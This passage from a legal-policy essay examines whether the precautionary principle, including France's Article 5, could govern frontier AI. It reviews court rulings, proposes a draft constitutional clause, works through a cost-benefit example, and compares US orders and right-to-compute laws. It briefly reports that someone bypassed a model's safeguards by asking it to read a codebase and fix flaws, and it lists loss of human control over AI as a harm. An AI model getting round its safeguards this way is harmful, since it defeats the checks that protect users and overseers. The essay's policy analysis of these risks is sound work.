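The weakest step in the argument is extending precaution from the environment to AI. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge authorities that contradict their position. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general or customary rule, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst held that in general international law it applies only to the environment.

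The most important recent ruling supports the beginning of their argument but leaves this gap open. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, agreed with the law of the sea tribunal that precaution is an integral part of due diligence, but it placed this within the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. It added that the principle guides states "where applicable". According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the court treated precaution as a guiding principle for interpretation. The court was not asked about AI, so its opinion does not rule out extending the principle to AI, but it offers little support for doing so.

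The human rights part of the argument has the same difficulty. The UN's Human Rights Committee was discussing environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development when it endorsed the precautionary approach in 2019. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was likewise discussing possible damage to the environment. The cases on dangerous activities give Druzin and colleagues better support, because the duty to regulate a waste site or a dam does not depend on precaution. A state that knew models could help novices make weapons and did nothing might well breach the right to life. But states have wide discretion over how to protect people, and France could cite the AI Act as evidence that it had acted.

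It is also unclear whether expert concern about AI would be enough to trigger Article 5. Druzin and colleagues treat the alarm of many leading experts as enough to meet the threshold of serious or irreversible damage. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the concern is not confined to a few researchers, but a court that asked for plausible indications of a risk would want to know what their opinions were based on.

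Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis say regulation would sacrifice definite benefits to guard against a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution who accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. That is a good reason for governments to act, but it does not show that the law requires them to.

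A French claimant would probably gain little by adding an international human rights argument. Opponents of the Cotentin-Maine power line invoked both the precautionary principle and the right to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. They used the same reasoning for both claims, and the Council of State rejected both for the same reasons.

### French proposals to put AI in the constitution

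The most recent official French work on AI risk focuses on generative AI and vulnerability. In February 2026 the national council for AI and digital affairs set up a commission of nine experts on the subject at the request of the minister for AI, and the commission reported on 10 November. Vie publique's *IA générative* (2026), an official summary, lists three kinds of risk: harm to individuals' thinking and autonomy, damage to social cohesion and democracy, and a business model that profits from people's weaknesses. In the report, which the Élysée published, the headings on individual and collective harm cover topics such as emotional attachment to chatbots, sexual deepfakes and elections, but do not mention precaution, pathogens or loss of control. The commission argues that existing law deals with these vulnerabilities only partially and unsuitably. The risks it describes are mostly already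 visible, so prevention is a more natural legal basis than Article 5.

Raphan (2020), a deputy, proposed in *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle relative à la Charte de l'intelligence artificielle* that the Constitution's preamble refer to a six-article charter on AI, just as it refers to the Environmental Charter. The main article reproduced the three laws Isaac Asimov wrote for the robots in his fiction. Under these laws, a system could not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It had to obey human orders unless they conflicted with that rule, and to protect its own existence unless that conflicted with the other two.

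As constitutional law, Raphan's bill would have been much stricter than Article 5 and much harder to apply. Article 5 holds French authorities responsible for their efforts, while the bill's first rule demanded a result that no developer can guarantee. The rule was addressed to the machine, but the bill denied AI systems legal personality and made whoever hosted or distributed them legally responsible. A company could therefore have breached the Constitution whenever its system failed to prevent an injury. The bill set no threshold of evidence, did not require public authorities to assess risks and did not mention scientific uncertainty.

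The bill went to the National Assembly's law committee in January 2020. On 4 June Raphan filed another constitutional bill on the responsible use of AI. A week later he withdrew it and, the same day, replaced it with a version tied to the UN's seventeen sustainable development goals. The new text would have required every citizen to undertake not to use, develop or encourage a system that hindered those goals. The goals include climate action and life on land, so this version came closer to protecting the environment, but it placed the duty on citizens. Neither charter entered the Constitution. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle et développement durable* (2020), the parliamentary file on the last version, lists only its filing.

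Unlike Article 5, both charters required audits that would become more frequent the faster a system gained autonomy in its decisions, without anyone having to prove a danger first. Raphan did not specify who would carry out the audits or what would happen to a system that failed one.

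## How would a precautionary clause for frontier AI have to be drafted?

Article 5 protects only the environment, so a clause for frontier AI would need its own text. Two decades of disputes over crops, phone masts and pesticides show its drafters which wordings made authorities study a risk and which let them skip the study.

### Harms and evidence

The clause should list the harms it covers. The obvious candidates are mass loss of life, loss of human control over an AI system, the disabling of essential infrastructure and severe environmental damage. The clause should also expressly cover harm that a criminal does with a model's help. It should exclude biased hiring systems and deepfakes, which are a matter for prevention.

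Applied to AI, France's threshold of "serious and irreversible" damage would exclude a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals for a month, because engineers could eventually restore the systems. The Rio wording, "serious or irreversible", would cover trivial harms that are permanent. A threshold of "grave, and either widespread or irreversible" damage would avoid both problems.

French courts require specific evidence that makes a grave harm credible. That is a sensible condition for restricting a model but not for studying it, because nobody has specific evidence about an untested model. The clause therefore needs separate triggers for assessment and restriction. Every model above a capability level would have to be assessed, as under the EU's AI Act, but a restriction would need specific evidence. Without that requirement, more research might never lift a restriction, as in Ecuador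 and the Philippines. Forecasts based on measured progress should count as evidence, and the authority should be free to hold a refusal to allow testing against the developer.

### Developers and assessors

Since France issues no permits for AI models, a clause would have to bind developers directly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues for doing this through a duty of care that requires developers to document their safety decisions and open them to outside audit. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not what is customary. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, even though most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could not excuse a missing safety test on the grounds that its rivals skip it too.

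Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level and companies must prove that they meet it. AI companies mostly govern themselves. The American nuclear regulator requires operators to show that they keep the risk of reactor failure below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. British operators must instead reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit. The British approach suits AI better for now, because a numerical limit depends on failure data like those engineers have for pumps, and nobody has comparable data on AI models.

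The developer should supply the evidence, since it has the model. But the burden of proof must be possible to meet, unlike the one in the Philippine golden rice ruling. The authority should specify which risks it wants tested, and drop the restriction if a competent study finds nothing serious.

Assessors need a right of access to models with safeguards switched off, because they cannot judge a model's full abilities from the safeguarded version alone. The duty should also begin before release. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own work, without any regulator seeing them.

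### Time limits and the courts

France's bans on fracking and GM maize fell outside Article 5 because they were permanent. A clause for AI should cover any restriction that rests on uncertain harm, however long it is meant to last, and each restriction should lapse after a few months unless the authority renews it and gives reasons. The Swiss moratorium shows that a deadline alone forces a new vote but not a review of the evidence, so the authority should also have to publish what assessors have found since its last decision.

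Permissions can also have time limits, as the French rulings on neonicotinoids required. This works for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can withdraw it when the permission expires. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, the developer can no longer withdraw it, so open-weight models have to be assessed before release.

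The clause should also specify how strictly courts review a decision. Otherwise the result may depend on the judge, as with India's GM mustard. The best model is the EU court's approach in *Pfizer*, which was to review the risk assessment strictly and the political choice lightly. Courts should also check that the authority compared the main alternatives, which French judges did not require in the power-line case.

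### Constitution or statute?

A constitutional clause binds the legislature, which matters if lawmakers are likely to relax a protection under industry pressure. But ordinary legislation has had more effect so far, including in the Paris court's order on pesticide assessments.

It would be sensible to put the duties in the constitution and leave technical thresholds, deadlines and the choice of agency to statute. A computing threshold written into a constitution would be out of date within a few years. The constitutional text must still apply on its own, or it would repeat the defect of the 1995 Barnier law. In the United States, drafters would also have to consider free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

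A clause that follows these choices might read:

> Before using or releasing one of the most capable AI models, developers shall give independent public assessors the access they need. If specific evidence makes it credible that a model could cause grave harm that is widespread or irreversible, including through misuse, public authorities shall compare the main alternatives and adopt proportionate measures. They shall weigh both the harm a measure would do and the harm it would prevent. Each measure lapses after three months unless the authorities renew it and publish what the assessors have since found. Parliament may define these models by statute, but this article applies even if it does not.

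### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An authority can hold back a model for three months while experts assess it. The hold delays the model's benefits, a loss of 2 units to society. If the model is dangerous, it would do 1,000 units of harm, and the assessment would prevent half of that.

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, the hold averts an expected 5 units of harm (1 per cent of 500). That exceeds the hold's cost of 2 units, so the authority should hold the model. If the chance is 0.3 per cent, the hold averts only 1.5 units and the authority should allow the release. The break-even chance is 0.4 per cent, the cost of the hold divided by the harm it can avert, and it changes a lot when those inputs change.

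| Change to the example | Break-even chance of danger |
|---|---|
| none | 0.4% |
| the harm is ten times larger | 0.04% |
| the hold costs 6 units, because foreign rivals gain ground | 1.2% |
| the assessment averts only a tenth of the harm, because similar models are available elsewhere | 2% |
| both the higher cost and the weaker assessment | 6% |

Whether the harm is reversible also changes the answer. Suppose the authority could withdraw the model after release and repair nine tenths of the harm. Only 100 units would then be at stake, the assessment would prevent half of that loss, and the break-even chance would rise to 4 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk, the authority should therefore hold the model if the harm is irreversible and release it if the harm is mostly repairable.

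A hold also keeps an option open, since the authority can still release the model three months later but cannot recall published weights. That option is more valuable the more scientists expect to learn during the hold. If they expect to learn nothing, the hold only causes delay. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example when a patient dies before a model helps find a treatment.

### Can precaution and innovation share a rule?

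The example has the same structure as Kaivanto's model in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*. Kaivanto argues that the two principles are compatible in their weak forms, which require regulators to weigh the harm from a false alarm as well as from a missed alarm. The regulator should stop the technology when the ratio of expected harm from a false alarm to expected harm from a missed alarm is low enough, allow it when the ratio is high enough, and wait and monitor in between.

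Suppose a screening test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. In the original example, if the risk before testing is above about 1.8 per cent, it stays above the 0.4 per cent break-even even after a clean result, so the authority should hold the model regardless. If the risk before testing is below about 0.05 per cent, even a flagged model is safe enough to release. The authority should follow the test only in the middle range between those figures. A better test widens that range, which is a good reason to spend money on assessment.

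If people don't trust the test, the middle range disappears, and everyone acts on their initial estimate. Kaivanto's model predicts that opinion then polarises, with some people demanding a ban and others demanding no limits at all. This fairly describes the French argument over GM maize.

Strong versions of either principle rule out trade-offs on some values, which amounts to treating one kind of mistake as infinitely bad. The principles then conflict in a way that evidence cannot resolve. The Philippine court's demand for full scientific certainty had this effect on golden rice.

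Kaivanto also points out that regulators can estimate the losses from a mistake for a particular application, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended set of uses, so nobody can list all the ways it might help or harm. Kaivanto therefore doubts that regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of limited length) are suitable for such models. The figure of 1,000 units is the weakest part of the example for the same reason. A clause should require an authority to state its assumptions and show which of them would change the decision, rather than produce a single calculated answer.

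### Triggers that exist without a clause

The US government has already forced the withdrawal of frontier models without a precautionary clause. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to comply. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

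According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave no details of the security concern in its letter and offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

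That is one party's account, but if it is right, the order would only partly satisfy the draft clause. The government had some specific evidence, and the restriction was short. Commerce lifted it after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). But the order reached far beyond the suspected flaw, and the letter contained no reasons that a court could check. A writer in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the real motive was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Written reasons would have made that suspicion easier to confirm or dismiss.

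Ten days before the order, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of unreleased models. Security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and developers may ask whether their model qualifies for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. That doesn't justify keeping secret the rules about who must take the test and what happens if a model fails.

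Companies also set their own triggers. In an amended stock-market filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. This is precaution in the proper sense, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided that it had met it, and can rewrite it. A clause could treat such a declaration as specific evidence that obliges the authority to act. Companies would then have a reason to set vague thresholds or to avoid checking whether they had met them, so the clause also needs independent tests.

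State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. LexisNexis reported that New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act, which will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. These duties cost little and give regulators information they would not otherwise have. But an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, and neither deadline delays a release. Reports are also of little use if nobody checks them, as France found with its nanomaterials register.

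### Objections

Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, forbids every option, including doing nothing. Releasing a model might help someone build a weapon, but withholding it might leave hospitals with software flaws the model would have found. Both harms are serious and uncertain, so a rule against taking such risks would forbid both choices. People who think the principle gives clear guidance are usually looking at only one of the risks. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, summarizes Sunstein's explanation that people hate losses more than they enjoy gains, so precaution draws their attention to the new danger and away from the benefits a restriction would prevent.

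This defeats any rule that says "avoid uncertain harm", but not one that requires an assessment and a proportionate response, because such a rule can lead to either result, as it does in the example at 1 per cent and 0.3 per cent. Sunstein's point about attention still applies to officials who follow the weaker rule. Article 5 covers the costs of a measure only through the word "proportionate", whereas the draft clause requires authorities to weigh the harm that the measure itself would do.

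The objection about competition between states is harder to answer. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese developers. If a rival state releases a similar model anyway, the hold costs more and prevents less harm. In the example, these effects together raise the break-even chance from 0.4 to 6 per cent. So a clause that applies in one country will justify fewer restrictions than one that several countries share, and an authority should have to consider whether a comparable model is already available. The objection is much weaker for a model well ahead of its rivals, and people also know least about the dangers of such a model.

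Assessment can be slower than the technology. France took three years to suspend titanium dioxide in food, which is far too long for AI. Assessors could save time by starting during training, which the draft clause would allow by requiring developers to give them access. Deciding what happens when assessors miss a deadline is harder. If the hold ends automatically, an understaffed agency will let everything through, but if it continues automatically, it may last for years, like India's hold on GM mustard. Under the draft clause, a minister can renew the hold while the assessment is unfinished, but must publish how far the assessors have got.

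Judges without scientific expertise can still check that qualified people examined the question, had access to the model and gave reasons. Secret evidence is harder for courts to handle than technical evidence. A court can review a classified benchmark only if some judges or court-appointed experts may see it, and a statute would have to allow that.

Critics also worry that a constitutional text is too rigid for a field that changes every few months. At least eight attempts to change France's Article 5 have failed, which partly supports them. However, a short clause that prescribes a procedure stays applicable longer than one that names techniques, and drafters can add an expiry date, as Switzerland did for its constitutional ban on GM crops. Herbosch (2026) draws on non-discrimination and liability law to argue similarly that sweeping ethical mandates and regulatory inaction both fail, and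 that narrow procedural safeguards such as documentation and clear accountability work better.

### The opposite model: a right to compute

Some American states are considering laws that, unlike a precautionary clause, protect the use of computers against regulation. Montana passed the first in April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), if a state or local restriction on the lawful private use of computing resources infringes property or free-expression rights, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act defines such an interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting children from deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres.

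The case for these laws is that the state should have to justify restricting people's use of a tool. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which advocates the laws, argue that existing law already punishes fraud and sabotage whether or not the culprit used AI. They want governments to regulate harmful conduct instead of computing capacity. They fear that licensing rules based on computing thresholds would eventually cover universities and start-ups, even if at first they covered only the largest developers. France's three annulled bans on GM maize give this argument some support.

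As a safeguard for critical infrastructure, Montana's law requires a company that lets AI control such a facility to write a risk management policy, but only after deploying the system. An earlier version of the bill required the ability to shut the system down, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

Few other states have followed Montana so far. New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional amendment under which the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed", as quoted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law*. The state's House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025). Legislators sent a New Hampshire bill modelled on Montana's for further study, and it did not become law, according to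 Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). Bills were pending in Ohio and South Carolina when Barkley and Chinault wrote, and Gizmodo reported that an Idaho measure had failed in committee. The American Legislative Exchange Council adopted a model bill in August 2025, according to the James Madison Institute, which supports the idea.

The phrase "demonstrably necessary" puts Montana's law at odds with precaution. In the worked example, a 1 per cent risk justifies holding the model. But the model would turn out harmless in 99 cases out of 100, and no official could demonstrate beforehand that the hold was necessary. A generous court might accept that reducing a small risk of catastrophe is a compelling interest, but the wording favours the developer whenever scientists disagree. The law has limited practical reach because it does not bind the federal government, which issued the June 2026 order,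 and a later Montana legislature can repeal it. An entrenched version like New Hampshire's would have been much harder to undo.

The right-to-compute model and the French courts both forbid excessive precautions. The two models differ over who bears the burden while the harm is uncertain. Where the state can repair the harm or punish whoever caused it, the right-to-compute model is more persuasive, because people lose nothing permanent by waiting for proof of harm. But when the harm is an epidemic, punishing whoever caused it is a poor substitute for assessing the risk beforehand.
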